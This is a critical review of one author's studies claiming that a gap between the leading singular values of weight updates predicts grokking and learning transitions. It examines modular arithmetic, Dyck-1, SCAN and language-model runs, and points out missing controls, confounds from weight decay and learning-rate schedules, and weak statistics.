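The short windows make it hard to conclude more. A window of three updates has only three singular values, so $g_{23}$ compares the last two, and there is no remaining group of directions for the leading ones to separate from. If the updates are at right angles and have lengths 3, 2 and 1, then $g_{23}=2^2-1^2=3$, which depends only on the lengths of the two shorter updates. If all three later become six times shorter, $g_{23}$ falls 36-fold, about as much as Xu reports.

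There were also too few windows to establish that $g_{23}$ began to fall before test accuracy began to rise. Even with a checkpoint every 100 steps, the Dyck-1 network that grokked at step 600 would have produced only six updates by then, enough for four overlapping windows. Xu later tested how stable the main directions were in a network learning three arithmetic operations, and found that even windows of 10 or 20 updates were too short to give reliable estimates beyond the first direction.

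### Modular arithmetic

The best evidence that the gap is a precursor comes from modular arithmetic. In the earlier version of the paper, Xu tracked the eigenvalues of the attention weights in the 12 single-task runs that grokked. The third to fifth eigenvalues were close to zero from early in training, so the difference between the second and third was nearly equal to the second. By the grokking step, this difference had fallen by a factor of 4.3 to 8.4 (6.6 on average). The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second rose from about 1.6 to 2.0.

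Xu describes a sequence in which $g_{23}$ falls, the two leading values nearly coincide, the commutator defect rises, the first value grows much larger than the second, and the network then groks. A ratio of 2.0 is modest, though larger than in Dyck-1 and SCAN, where the two leading values were still nearly equal when the networks grokked.

In individual runs, the gap's behaviour looks more like a steady decline than a trigger for grokking. The gap fell further in networks that took longer to grok, with a rank correlation of about 0.92 between the grokking step and the size of the fall. It was 0.30 when the first network grokked at step 1,800 and 0.14 when the last grokked at step 3,600. If grokking started at a critical gap size, these values should be similar, and the gap should take longer to reach that size in the slower networks. But the gap shrank at a roughly similar pace in all the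 runs, and the networks grokked at different gap sizes. Weight decay alone would shrink a weight that gradients don't maintain 6.6-fold in about 1,900 steps.

These measurements also end at the grokking step, when test accuracy has already passed 95%, so part of the fall may have happened while the network was generalising.

For the updates, the average fall is about 40-fold. Xu gives the same average in the paper on functional modes, which uses windows of 20 updates instead of 10, with individual runs ranging from 15 to 110. That paper also has better controls. They include the two operations that never grokked even with weight decay:

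| Networks | Runs | Runs in which $g_{23}$ fell | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four operations that grok, with weight decay | 12 | 12 | 40 times |
| The same four, without weight decay | 12 | 0 | 1.2 times |
| Two operations that never grok, with weight decay | 6 | 1 | 1.5 times |
| The same two, without weight decay | 6 | 0 | 1.1 times |

This paper also has one exception among 24 controls, but the controls are a different set. Its exceptional run had weight decay, while the theoretical paper's did not.

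The six runs in the third row are the most informative because they keep weight decay and still fail to generalise. Five of them show no fall, so weight decay alone does not produce it. If the fall were unrelated to grokking, all five runs without it would be among these six, rather than the 12 that grokked, only about once in 1,400 tries. But the 18 runs cover six operations, and three seeds of the same operation are not independent. If each operation counts as a single case, the match would arise by chance once in 15 tries. The sixth run showed the fall without generalising, and one such false alarm in six runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

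It is unclear how large the exceptional fall was. Xu calls it comparable to those in the networks that grokked, where the smallest was 15-fold. But one fall that large would bring the average of six runs to at least 2.5, and the reported average is 1.5, so either the fall was smaller or the average leaves it out. The fall came at step 41,700, more than ten times as late as grokking in any of the successful networks, so the false-alarm rate may also depend on how long training continues.

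In this table, Xu compares values from early in training with values from after grokking, but a fall between those two points could happen before, during or after the jump in accuracy. The controls never grok and so have no corresponding late point, which means the comparison also depends on which step Xu chose for them.

Updates that became 6.3 times shorter would explain the whole effect, and updates can shorten even if the optimiser's steps stay the same size. An update made of 100 steps is 100 steps long if they all point in the same direction, but only about 10 steps long if they point in random directions, which makes $g_{23}$ 100 times smaller. A network that has found a solution may well stop moving consistently in one direction. A network that fails to generalise under weight decay may never settle, because the decay keeps weakening its memorised answers and the gradient keeps restoring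 them.

Xu reports that analyses of the total displacement from the initial weights and of the singular values of the attention matrices agree with the one based on updates. In all three, an edge forms while the network memorises its data, sharpens when it groks and then stabilises. Xu calls the three analyses independent, but they use the same training runs, so they would share any effect of weight decay or shrinking updates.

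In modular arithmetic, the gap seems to start changing before test accuracy jumps, and this change is mostly absent from networks that fail to generalise. That makes it a precursor of the jump, but not necessarily of learning the rule. In the network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered, the Fourier mechanism grew for thousands of epochs while test loss stayed flat. A gap that changes over the same period may accompany this learning rather than precede it.

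### A two-layer network with 15 seeds

The study with the most seeds, *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, is also by Xu, so it is not an outside replication. It trained a much simpler network, with one hidden layer of 2,048 units that each square their input, on 40% of the sums modulo 71. Fifteen runs had a weight decay of 0.0002, and 15 controls with the same seeds had none. Training accuracy reached 100% by epoch 25. Test accuracy passed 50% at a median of epoch 102 with weight decay, but never did without it.

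Xu set an alarm to fire when $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$, here a ratio of eigenvalues, grew by a factor of more than 2.7 within 25 epochs. The alarm could not fire before epoch 100. It fired in all 15 networks that grokked, at a median of epoch 174, and in none of the controls. But it came a median of 35 epochs after test accuracy reached 99%, so in these networks the signal follows generalisation.

Part of the lag could come from the 20-epoch window. With a window of 5, the alarm fired at epochs 144 to 153 in three networks. That is still slightly later than when a typical network reached 99%, around epoch 139. Short windows also caused false alarms in the controls, and with a window of 10 the alarm fired in only one of the three networks that grokked.

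The eigenvalues from one of the runs that grokked show how much depends on the definition of the gap. The last column is $g_{23}$:

| Epoch | $\sigma_2$ | $\sigma_3$ | $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ | $\sigma_2-\sigma_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.46 | 0.027 | 17 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.020 | 27 | 0.52 |
| 175 | 0.0059 | 0.00014 | 43 | 0.0058 |
| 200 | 0.0044 | 0.00002 | 212 | 0.0044 |
| 300 | 0.0026 | 0.000008 | 310 | 0.0026 |

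Between epochs 25 and 300, the ratio grew 18-fold while the difference shrank about 170-fold, so whether the gap opened or closed depends on which measure is used.

The difference would also have failed to identify the network that grokked, because $g_{23}$ almost certainly fell further in the control with the same seed, which never generalised. The two networks had similar spectra at epoch 25. By epoch 300 the control's largest eigenvalue had fallen to 0.00096 and its $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ was 1.5, so its $g_{23}$ was at most 0.0003, compared with 0.0026 in the network that grokked.

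The rise in the ratio is not necessary for grokking either. Xu repeated the experiment with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. These networks also grokked, reaching 99% test accuracy at a median of epoch 530, but the alarm fired in none of the 15 runs. Their late ratio was only 1.4 times that of the controls, compared with 229 times for squaring units. A single direction dominated the updates throughout. Xu concludes that the signal appears only with certain kinds of unit.

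Even with squaring units, the ratio varied widely. In separate runs with five seeds per setting and 600 epochs, the late ratio was 1,949 at a weight decay of 0.00005, 14 at 0.0001, 7 at 0.0002 and 20 at 0.0005. In the main experiment, the ratio at 0.0002 was about 300, measured between epochs 200 and 400. The ratio may peak after grokking and then fall.

The paper's title refers to a theorem that Yuandong Tian proved in 2025, according to which hidden units with similar activations push each other apart. Let each column of $F$ contain one unit's activations on all the training examples. The theorem concerns the signs in the matrix $B=(F^\top F+\lambda I)^{-1}$. For a network with two units,

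$$F^\top F+\lambda I=\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\b&c\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\frac{1}{ac-b^2}\begin{pmatrix}c&-b\\-b&a\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the units are similar, $b$ is positive and the corresponding entry of $B$ is negative, which produces the repulsion. With more than two units, the same rule applies to the similarity between two units that remains after accounting for all the other units.

Xu checked this rule on the 200 most similar pairs of units and found that the signs followed it in 86.5% of pairs at epoch 50 and 98.5% at epoch 300. But the rule is an identity of linear algebra, which holds for any activations, including random ones. In the simplified form that Xu computed, the remaining similarity of units $j$ and $\ell$ is exactly $-\lambda^2B_{j\ell}$, so its sign must always be opposite to that of $B_{j\ell}$. Any departure from the rule comes from numerical error, and the rise in agreement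 is not evidence that repulsion sets in during training. Xu also notes that agreement reached about 95% at epoch 175, when the alarm fired, but the previous check was at epoch 100, so agreement could have reached that level earlier.

Another signal in this study did come early: how far the similarities between the network's internal responses to different training examples depart from a uniform pattern. With squaring units and the original settings, it crossed Xu's threshold at a median of epoch 17, which was 84 epochs before test accuracy reached 50%. It crossed in all 15 networks that grokked and in none of the 15 controls without weight decay. When Xu varied the modulus and the amount of training data over 60 further runs, the signal crossed the threshold at about the same epoch in all of them, including those that failed to grok within the training budget. The signal therefore distinguished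 runs with weight decay from runs without it, but did not predict which networks would generalise.

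## What the dominant update directions do in the network

The leading directions of a network's updates could carry the computation the network is learning, or they could be a by-product of training, like the steady shrinkage that weight decay causes. The size of the gap doesn't show which is true, so Xu has nudged trained networks along these directions, deleted the directions from finished networks and, most recently, withheld them during training.

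### Nudging a network along a direction

In the paper on functional modes, Xu takes a direction $v_k$ in the space of attention weights and moves the weights a short way along it, by 0.5% of their total length. For each input pair $(a,b)$, Xu records how far the network's internal activations $h$ move:

$$f_k(a,b)=\big\|h(a,b;\theta+\varepsilon v_k)-h(a,b;\theta)\big\|^2.$$

With modulus 97, $f_k$ is a table of 9,409 numbers, one for each input pair. Xu calls a direction a functional mode if its table has a pattern that reflects the algebra of the task.

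To look for such a pattern in a network that adds, Xu averages all the entries with the same value of $a+b$. This leaves 97 numbers, which Xu splits into waves of 48 frequencies. The Fourier concentration $F$ is the share of the total power at the strongest frequency. If every frequency had equal power, $F$ would be 1/48, or 0.021.

Xu uses 0.021 as the baseline, but this is too low. $F$ is the largest of 48 shares, and the largest share exceeds the average even in pure noise. For independent random numbers, its expected value is

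$$\frac{1}{48}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{48}\right)\approx0.093,$$

and it exceeds 0.136 about one time in 20. A concentration of 0.40, the highest that Xu reports for addition, is therefore about 4 times what noise would give, rather than 19 times. That is still far too high to be chance.

Squaring can also double the frequency. If the activations change as $\cos(13s)$, where $s$ is the position of $a+b$ on the circle, the square is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(26s)$, so a network that used frequency 13 could show a peak at 26. For addition, the peak at 26 is not just an effect of squaring, because Xu also analysed the unsquared changes along their first principal component and found 67% of the power at that frequency.

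### Results by operation

Xu took all of the following spectra from networks with one random seed, after they had grokked:

| Operation | Inputs grouped by | Strongest frequency in first three directions | Highest concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | $a+b$ | 26, 26, 25 | 0.40 |
| Multiplication | Sum of discrete logarithms | 29, 29, 29 | 0.32 |
| Subtraction | $a-b$ | 16, 6, 32 | 0.19 |
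| Sum of squares | Five different groupings | No consistent frequency | 0.10–0.15 |

Addition gives the simplest result, but the boundary between the dominant directions and the rest is not sharp. The second direction has a concentration of 0.16, lower than the fourth's 0.18, and the fifth also peaks at frequency 26. Xu counts the first three directions as the edge, although the gap usually falls after the first under the weighted rule.

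Multiplication looks disordered until one relabels the numbers. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. The discrete logarithm of a number is the power of 3 that produces it:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

To multiply 4 by 5 modulo 7, we add their logarithms, which are also 4 and 5, to get 9, or 3 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 3 is 6, which matches $4\times5=20$, or 6 modulo 7. Multiplying nonzero numbers is therefore equivalent to adding their logarithms, and a network can do it with the same rotations it uses for addition. A wave that is smooth when the numbers are ordered by logarithm is jagged in the usual order, so an ordinary Fourier transform spreads it over many frequencies.

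In Xu's multiplication network, reordering by logarithm raised the first direction's concentration from 0.054 to 0.32. The same reordering reduced the addition network's concentrations to 20–30% of their previous values, so it does not always create peaks.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, independently confirmed that networks multiply in this way. In a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113, the vectors that represent the numbers appeared to use every frequency when analysed in the usual order, but in logarithmic order they used mainly four. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 496 had more than 85% of their power at a single frequency in logarithmic order, and none did in the usual order. Nguyen found the same mechanism in about 80% of random seeds.

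The result for subtraction is harder to explain, since subtraction is addition with one sign reversed. Its first three directions peak at different frequencies, and their average concentration of 0.16 is no higher than that of the directions below them. Xu reports this as a negative result. Grouping inputs by $a-b$ may miss part of what the network does. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that subtraction networks learn sparse frequencies, as addition networks do. However, a transformer that had grokked subtraction could not be transferred to any elementary arithmetic task, even subtraction itself. The paper suggests that the algorithms for subtraction and addition may be quite different.

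For $x^2+y^2$, none of the five groupings gave a concentration much above the noise level, so Xu tried to predict the activation changes from combinations of waves. Waves in $a+b$ and waves in the logarithms together explained 3–4% of the variance, and adding their products raised this to 15–16%. Xu takes this as a sign that the network combines addition with multiplication, as in $(a+b)^2-2ab$, and says the products help specifically with this task. But adding the products also raised the explained variance by 9–11 percentage points for addition and 10–11 for multiplication, compared with 12 for $x^2+y^2$. A regression with many more inputs usually fits better, so the gain is weak evidence that the network combines the two operations.

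Even the clean results may come from the network itself rather than from the direction of the nudge. After grokking modular addition, a network computes with a few frequencies, so almost any disturbance to its attention weights may produce changes at those frequencies. This could be why the fifth direction also peaks at 26. Nudging the same network along random directions would test this, but Xu reports no such control for the Fourier results.

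Xu says that the same frequencies appear in the finished circuit, and attributes frequency 25 for addition modulo 97 to Nanda and colleagues. But their network did addition modulo 113 and did not use frequency 25. Since networks trained from different seeds learn different frequencies, the update directions have to be compared with the finished circuit of the same network.

Xu also checked whether the directions were concentrated in particular parts of the network and found that they were not. No block of weights (one type of matrix in one attention head) held more than about 14% of a direction's squared length. Xu calls this barely above an even share of 12.5%, but there are 32 such blocks, so an even share would be about 3%. The directions are spread widely, but less evenly than Xu concludes.

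### What tasks share

When one network learns several tasks, Xu asks whether its leading directions serve all of them. For each task, Xu measures how strongly the loss gradients of individual examples point along a direction, and turns the average squared values $U_1,\dots,U_T$ into a sharedness score:

$$S=\frac{(U_1+\dots+U_T)^2}{T\,(U_1^2+\dots+U_T^2)}.$$

A direction scores 1 if all three tasks use it equally and 1/3 if only one task uses it. Directions above the edge scored 0.8–0.9 and those below it 0.3–0.5. This agrees with Xu's earlier finding that deleting any one of the first three whole-run components worsens performance on every task.

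Xu goes further and argues that $x^2+y^2$ reuses the machinery of addition. Frequency 26, the frequency of the separate addition network, held 9% of the response's power in a network trained on $x^2+y^2$ alone and 20% in a network that also learned addition and multiplication. However, Xu measures the response in the shared layers, before the three output heads. Those layers process the same pair $(a,b)$ for every task, so they would contain addition's frequencies even if the head for $x^2+y^2$ did not use them. To show reuse, one would have to remove these frequencies from that head's input and see whether its accuracy falls.

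A later test casts doubt on whether update directions are informative in networks trained on several tasks. Xu (2026), in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, measured how the score of the correct answer depends on each component of the embedded input, and how much a small change in the attention weights alters that dependence. In single-task networks, moving the weights along the leading update directions had a larger effect than moving them along a random direction, up to about 9 times larger for addition and 3 to 4 times for the other operations. In a network trained on four tasks, the effect was only 0.1 to 0.9 times that of a random direction.

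Xu attributes this to the optimiser, since each update reflects momentum, rescaling, weight decay and conflicts between the tasks as well as the current gradients. In the four-task network, directions computed from each task's own gradients had 20 to 45 times the effect of random ones. Xu points out that some of this improvement is automatic, because the gradient and the measured sensitivity come from the same derivatives.

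### Gradient and weight decay along the leading direction

Because AdamW applies weight decay separately, each update splits exactly into a gradient part and a decay part:

$$\Delta\theta=\Delta\theta_{\text{grad}}-\eta\lambda\theta.$$

In the lifecycle paper, Xu projects both parts onto the leading direction $v_1$ and compares their squares. If the gradient moves the weights by 1 unit along $v_1$ and weight decay moves them by 3, the gradient's share is $1/(1+9)$, or 10%. On brackets (Dyck-1) and commands (SCAN), this share changes sharply when the networks grok:

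| Gradient's share of movement along $v_1$ | Before grokking | At grokking | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 97.6% | 5.3% | 87% |
| SCAN | 88.7% | 0.2% | 2% |

Weight decay accounts for about 95% of the squared movement at grokking in Dyck-1 and 99.8% in SCAN. Xu describes a two-phase lifecycle in which the leading direction first contributes to learning the task and then to compressing the weights. The figures from late in training support this for SCAN but not for Dyck-1, where the gradient again accounts for most of the movement.

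At grokking, the gradient and weight decay push the same way along $v_1$, whereas in a trained network they normally oppose each other and the gradient restores what decay removes. Where both push inwards, shrinking the weights along $v_1$ lowers the training loss. The network may be discarding remnants of its memorised solution, much as Nanda and colleagues observed in modular addition, although Xu's measurements do not show what it is discarding.

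Xu also reports that this alignment appears if and only if a network groks. But the networks that did not grok were trained without weight decay, so they had no decay part for the gradient to align with.

Xu tested what weight decay does after grokking by continuing to train a Dyck-1 network at four strengths of decay. Xu used a linear probe, which predicts nesting depth from a weighted sum of the activations, to measure how directly the network represented depth. If the probe predicted depth perfectly, its $R^2$ would be 1.

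| Weight decay after grokking | Test accuracy | Linear probe $R^2$ | Length of weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 0.99 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 0.90 | 17.7 |
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 98.2% | 0.85 | 15.3 |
| 2.0 | 98.5% | 0.71 | 14.3 |

A small neural network probe recovered depth with an $R^2$ of about 0.99 in every case, so stronger decay changed how the network encoded depth without erasing that information. Xu concludes that weight decay drives compression and not generalisation. The experiment supports the claim about compression, but it can't support the claim about generalisation, because it starts from a network that has already generalised, and none of the Dyck-1 networks trained without decay ever did.

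### Three proposed classes

Xu sorts the tasks into three "universality classes" by what the leading direction does after grokking:

| Class | Task | Late gradient share | Rotation of $v_1$ between windows | Functional content ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Modular arithmetic | "High" | "Moderate" | "High" |
| Mixed | Dyck-1 | 87% | 18° | 0.80 |
| Compression | SCAN | 2% | 8° | 0.04 |

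According to Xu, in the functional class the gradient continues to drive the direction, while in the compression class weight decay shrinks the weights along it without affecting the outputs. Each class has only one task or family of tasks, so the classes so far describe just three cases, and the entries for modular arithmetic are verbal descriptions rather than measurements.

Xu attributes the differences to spare capacity. When a network has many more weights than it needs, weight decay can shrink many directions without doing harm. The SCAN network has about 730 weights per training example, which Xu treats as high redundancy, but the Dyck-1 network has 3,000, so by this measure it should show more compression than SCAN. Xu also predicts that large language models will belong to the compression class, but has not tested this.

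The classes are also supposed to follow from the equation for the gap, in which the middle term (damping) represents weight decay and the last term (driving) represents the gradient. But the damping term can only shrink a gap, as Xu notes in the theoretical paper, while according to the lifecycle paper, weight decay keeps the gap wide. Weight decay could widen the gap through the driving term, which includes the effect of decay on the weights, but then the two terms would no longer separate the gradient from weight decay.

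The evidence for functional content in Dyck-1 is weaker than the concentration suggests. Grouping the response by the 13 possible nesting depths gives a concentration of $F=0.87$ at the lowest frequency. A response that rose linearly with depth would give 0.62, so a high value requires little more than a smooth dependence on depth. The directions below the edge also peak at this frequency.

### Small moves and complete removal

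In Dyck-1, moving the weights slightly along $v_1$ after grokking hardly changes the outputs, and the curvature of the loss in that direction is only 0.078. But deleting the part of the attention weights that lies along the first two directions lowers accuracy by 26 to 62 percentage points, depending on the stage of training, while deleting two random directions has no measurable effect.

Xu resolves this apparent paradox by saying that the network depends on the orientation of the direction but not on displacement along it. This can't be right, because deleting a direction is a displacement along it:

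$$\theta\;\longrightarrow\;\theta-(v_1\cdot\theta)\,v_1.$$

The two tests move the weights along the same line, one by a little and the other all the way to zero.

A network with a single weight shows why the results can differ. Suppose it gives the correct answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$ and that training has brought $w$ to 8:

| Weight | Probability of correct answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
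| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.00034 |
| 7.92 (1% smaller) | 0.9996 | 0.00036 |
| 0 (removed) | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The loss is almost flat at $w=8$, with a curvature of about 0.0003, yet the network is useless without the weight. There is only one direction to move in, so direction can't explain the difference. The effect of a small change depends on the slope and curvature near the current weights, whereas removing the weight moves the network to a point far away. Measuring accuracy at several points between the current weights and removal would show where accuracy starts to fall.

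The comparison with random directions does not account for this difference in distance. Weight decay moves the weights along $v_1$ in proportion to how much of the weight vector already lies along $v_1$, so if decay moves them far, deleting $v_1$ must remove a large component. Deleting two random directions in a space of 100,000 dimensions typically removes a component less than 0.5% as long as the weight vector. Xu argues that size can't explain the result because both tests remove two dimensions, but removing the same number of dimensions can move the weights by very different distances. A fair control would move the weights in random directions by the same distance as the deletion.

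The SCAN results fit this explanation. Deleting the leading directions lowered accuracy by 49 points in a network trained with weight decay, but by only 3 points in one trained without it, where updates have no built-in tendency to point along the weights. So the deletion shows that the finished network depends on something that lies along these directions, perhaps just a large part of its attention weights. It does not show that the network had to move along them to learn.

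### A causal test without an intervention

The theoretical paper includes a test that Xu labels a causal intervention. It asks whether the theory can rank the directions in a window by how much each one improves the test loss. The predicted importance of direction $j$ is

$$\alpha_j\,(v_j\cdot\nabla L_{\text{train}})\,(v_j\cdot\nabla L_{\text{test}}).$$

The two gradient terms measure whether a step that lowers the training loss also lowers the test loss. The stability coefficient $\alpha_j$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how steadily the direction persists. In the theory, it depends on the gap, but here Xu estimates it by comparing the two halves of the window.

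Xu applied this to one network learning three arithmetic tasks, at nine points between steps 8,000 and 24,000, and calculated the correlation between predicted and estimated importance:

| Updates in window | Correlation with $\alpha_j$ | Correlation without $\alpha_j$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

Xu emphasises the correlation of 0.75 and attributes the low values for windows of 10 and 20 updates to noise in $\alpha_j$. This is plausible, since half of a ten-update window contains only five updates. But the highest correlation in the table, 0.76, comes from leaving out the stability coefficient, which is what the spectral theory adds to ordinary gradient arithmetic. A window of 30 updates also covers 6,000 steps, a large part of the transition under study. Most of Xu's other tests use ten updates or fewer.

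Nor did Xu remove any direction from the updates. The estimated importance is a first-order approximation,

$$(v_j\cdot\nabla L_{\text{test}})\,(v_j\cdot\Delta\theta),$$

which multiplies the slope of the test loss by the distance moved. It shares a factor with the prediction, the slope of the test loss along $v_j$. The two can therefore rank directions similarly even if their other factors are unrelated, provided that those factors keep the same sign.

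First-order estimates are also unreliable for large weight changes. In the one-weight network, the slope at $w=8$ gives a predicted loss increase of 0.0027 when the weight is removed, but the actual increase is about 260 times larger. In Xu's network, first-order estimates of the total change in test loss had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual changes. The estimates are therefore informative about the total, but this correlation does not show whether the estimated contribution of any single direction is accurate.

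Actually removing a direction throughout training would include these nonlinear effects and let the rest of the network compensate. In a related case, a first-order estimate proved misleading. Because the gradient lies mostly in the most curved directions of the loss, *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* inferred that following only those directions would reduce the loss about as well, provided that a linear approximation held. But as *BSFA* (2025) describes, updates restricted to the most curved directions stopped reducing the training loss, while updates restricted to the remaining directions kept working. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same when several copies of a network trained separately and periodically combined their updates. These are directions of high curvature rather than Xu's update directions, but a first-order estimate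 could be misleading here in the same way.

### Withholding directions during training

In April 2026, Xu ran the missing experiment. At each training step, Xu either removed three directions from the gradient of the attention weights or kept only three, using either the leading directions or random ones drawn afresh each time. The embeddings, feed-forward layers and output matrix trained normally. These are the averages for addition over three seeds:

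| Gradient of the attention weights | Grokking step (98% accuracy) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3,358 |
| Three leading directions removed | 3,300 |
| Three random directions removed | 3,358 |
| Only three leading directions kept | 1,525 |
| Only three random directions kept | 1,425 |

Removing the leading directions made almost no difference, so grokking in this setting does not require following the gradient along them. Keeping only three directions more than doubled the speed, but random directions worked just as well. Xu attributes the speed-up to the restriction to three dimensions, and concludes that the leading directions are useful for diagnosis but are not the only causal route to generalisation.

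Another explanation is that these networks hardly need to train their attention weights. Three random directions out of 131,072 contain about 0.5% of a gradient's length. AdamW then rescales this remainder, so the attention weights receive mostly noise. In a second version of the experiment, Xu restricted the finished update, after the rescaling and weight decay. Keeping three random directions then left the attention weights almost frozen, yet the networks grokked addition at about step 1,470 and multiplication at about step 1,570, roughly twice as fast as usual. Freezing the attention weights completely would show whether the networks need to train them. If the networks still grokked, generalisation could not depend on the leading directions of the attention updates, and the attention weights are the only ones that Xu's edge covers in most of the grokking experiments.

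This experiment left the embeddings and feed-forward layers free to learn. That may be why grokking still occurred, when it had not in Xu's earlier experiment, which restricted training to 16 directions taken from the whole run.

Specific directions in a network's embeddings, the vectors that represent its input symbols, can matter a great deal. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained networks without attention layers to combine permutations of five objects. Each coordinate of the embedding is a list of numbers, one for each of the 120 permutations. They used only the multiplication table to calculate a 16-dimensional subspace of such lists that suits the task. For modular addition, the same construction gives the cosine and sine of a frequency.

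When Jeong and colleagues restricted the embeddings to this subspace, the median grokking step fell from 64,050 to 150. Projecting the embeddings onto it once, before training, was nearly as effective, with grokking at steps 240 to 270. The grokking step also varied smoothly with how close the embeddings initially were to the subspace. A curve fitted only to networks with altered starting points predicted a median grokking step of 63,158 for unaltered networks.

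They also withheld the subspace by allowing only embeddings that cannot distinguish some permutations from others. One extreme embedding records only whether a permutation is even or odd. Each combination of even and odd inputs then has 60 equally common answers, so no network using it can exceed 1/60 accuracy, or 1.7%. In the experiments, accuracy stopped at the ceiling calculated in advance. In ordinary runs, the embeddings moved towards the 16-dimensional subspace long before test accuracy rose. A spectral edge computed from attention weights alone would not detect this movement.

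## Gap measurements in language-model training

When a network groks, its test accuracy jumps, and one can check whether the gap moved first. A language model's loss mostly falls gradually, so there is usually no jump to compare with. Xu instead compares the gap with the validation loss, the loss on text held out from training. According to the theory, learning should proceed steadily while the gap is wide and stall when it closes.

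### Two training runs

Xu tested this on the short-story model from the random-walk comparison and on GPT-2:

| | Short-story model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 51 million | 124 million |
| Training text | TinyStories, a collection of simple stories | FineWeb, then OpenWebText (both web text) |
| Optimiser | AdamW, weight decay 0.5 | AdamW, weight decay 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | Cosine schedule on FineWeb, then constant at 0.00003 |
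| Steps covered | 0–10,000 | 13,800–25,600 |
| Windows in the main test | 72 | 41 |

Each update covers 200 steps and each window holds ten updates, so neighbouring windows share nine of their ten updates. One run of the short-story model has 50 updates, which make 41 windows but only five that don't overlap. These tests therefore have much less data than 41 separate windows would provide.

### Rise, plateau and collapse

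Xu trained the short-story model with four random seeds. In every run, the ratio $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ went through the same three phases:

| Phase | Steps | $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 1,000–5,000 | From about 1.2 to a peak of 1.6–1.9 | 70–80% of the total improvement |
| Plateau | 5,000–7,000 | Near its peak | Slow improvement |
| Collapse | 7,000–9,000 | Falls below 1.2 | Levels off |

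This only partly fits the theory. The loss levelled off when the gap closed, but most of the learning happened while the gap was still opening, and the loss fell slowly when the gap was widest.

The collapse began at about step 7,500 (±300) in all four runs, and Xu calls the pattern universal. But the runs presumably shared a learning-rate schedule, and any effect of the schedule would appear at the same step in each. In an earlier study of the same architecture, with the same peak learning rate, weight decay and checkpoint spacing, Xu lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve after 1,500 steps. If the four runs did the same and the curve ended at zero, the learning rate at step 7,500 was 20% of its peak.

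The earlier study also mixed a second task into the stories. In a tenth of the training sequences, the model had to recall a value paired with a codeword. Xu doubled the weight of this task at step 4,000. Accuracy on it swung up and down until about step 7,000, and then the swings died away. In the spectral-edge paper, Xu describes the model's two dominant directions as "drift and oscillation". If those runs included the codeword task, the collapse may just mark the end of the oscillation. A run with a constant learning rate and no second task would show whether the three phases belong to ordinary language learning.

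### The change of training data

GPT-2's training data switched from FineWeb to OpenWebText at step 17,800. In the theoretical paper, Xu reports that the gap position was 3 before the switch and 2 after it. But Xu chose position 3 because it matched the loss, not because it had the largest ratio, so the reported shift may depend on the rule for choosing the position.

Xu could locate the switch in training data to within 200 to 400 steps from $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ alone. But the learning-rate schedule and the hardware changed at the same step, and a new learning rate can move the gap by altering the lengths of the updates. There was no control run that changed the learning rate but kept the old text. The validation loss also fell from 3.291 to 3.162 between two checkpoints, three times as much as in the preceding 3,800 steps, so monitoring the loss would have detected the switch at least as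 well.

The change appeared throughout the network. Xu measured $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ separately in eight groups of weights, and its correlation with the loss ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. One group was the layer-normalisation weights, which number only 38,000 and mostly rescale activations. A change in the learning rate would affect every group at once, so the similar correlations do not help link the ratio to anything the model learned.

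### Correlation with the loss

In the theoretical paper, Xu reports an absolute correlation of 0.656 between the gap ratio and the validation loss in GPT-2. For the short-story model, the absolute correlation is 0.359 when both are measured at the same time, and 0.669 when the gap is measured five windows (1,000 steps) after the loss.

These correlations are weak evidence because they come from few separate windows. As a rough guide, two unrelated sets of five independent measurements have a correlation of at least 0.66, positive or negative, about 23% of the time. Choosing the best of several lags makes a high value even more likely.

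The correlations also vary widely between runs of the short-story model. In the paper on training trajectories, the best correlations for the four seeds are 0.738, 0.497, 0.296 and 0.185, averaging 0.43. Xu also tried a simple measure of how fast the weights drift, the length of the average update in each window. Its correlations average 0.50 for this model, slightly better than the gap's. The gap did better in GPT-2, with 0.870 for $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ against 0.603 for speed.

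The sign of the correlation also changes during training. In GPT-2 it was about −0.95 late in the first stage of training, 0.83 after the switch and −0.75 once the model began to overfit. In the short-story model it was negative while the ratio rose and positive while it collapsed, as it must be if the loss keeps falling throughout.

Xu emphasises the correlation within the collapse phase, which averages 0.94 with one way of marking the phases and 0.64 with another. But any two falling curves tend to be highly correlated, even if they are unrelated. For example, if the ratio falls evenly from 1.8 to 1.2 over five measurements while the loss goes 1.30, 1.26, 1.23, 1.21, 1.20, the correlation is 0.97. The theory is also about how fast the loss falls, so a better test would compare the gap with the slope of the loss instead of its level.

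### Which comes first

With windows of 10 updates, the short-story model's loss changes one checkpoint before $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ does. With windows of 20, the ratio changes first, also by one checkpoint. Xu explains that a longer window covers more of the training history, which makes the gap a leading indicator.

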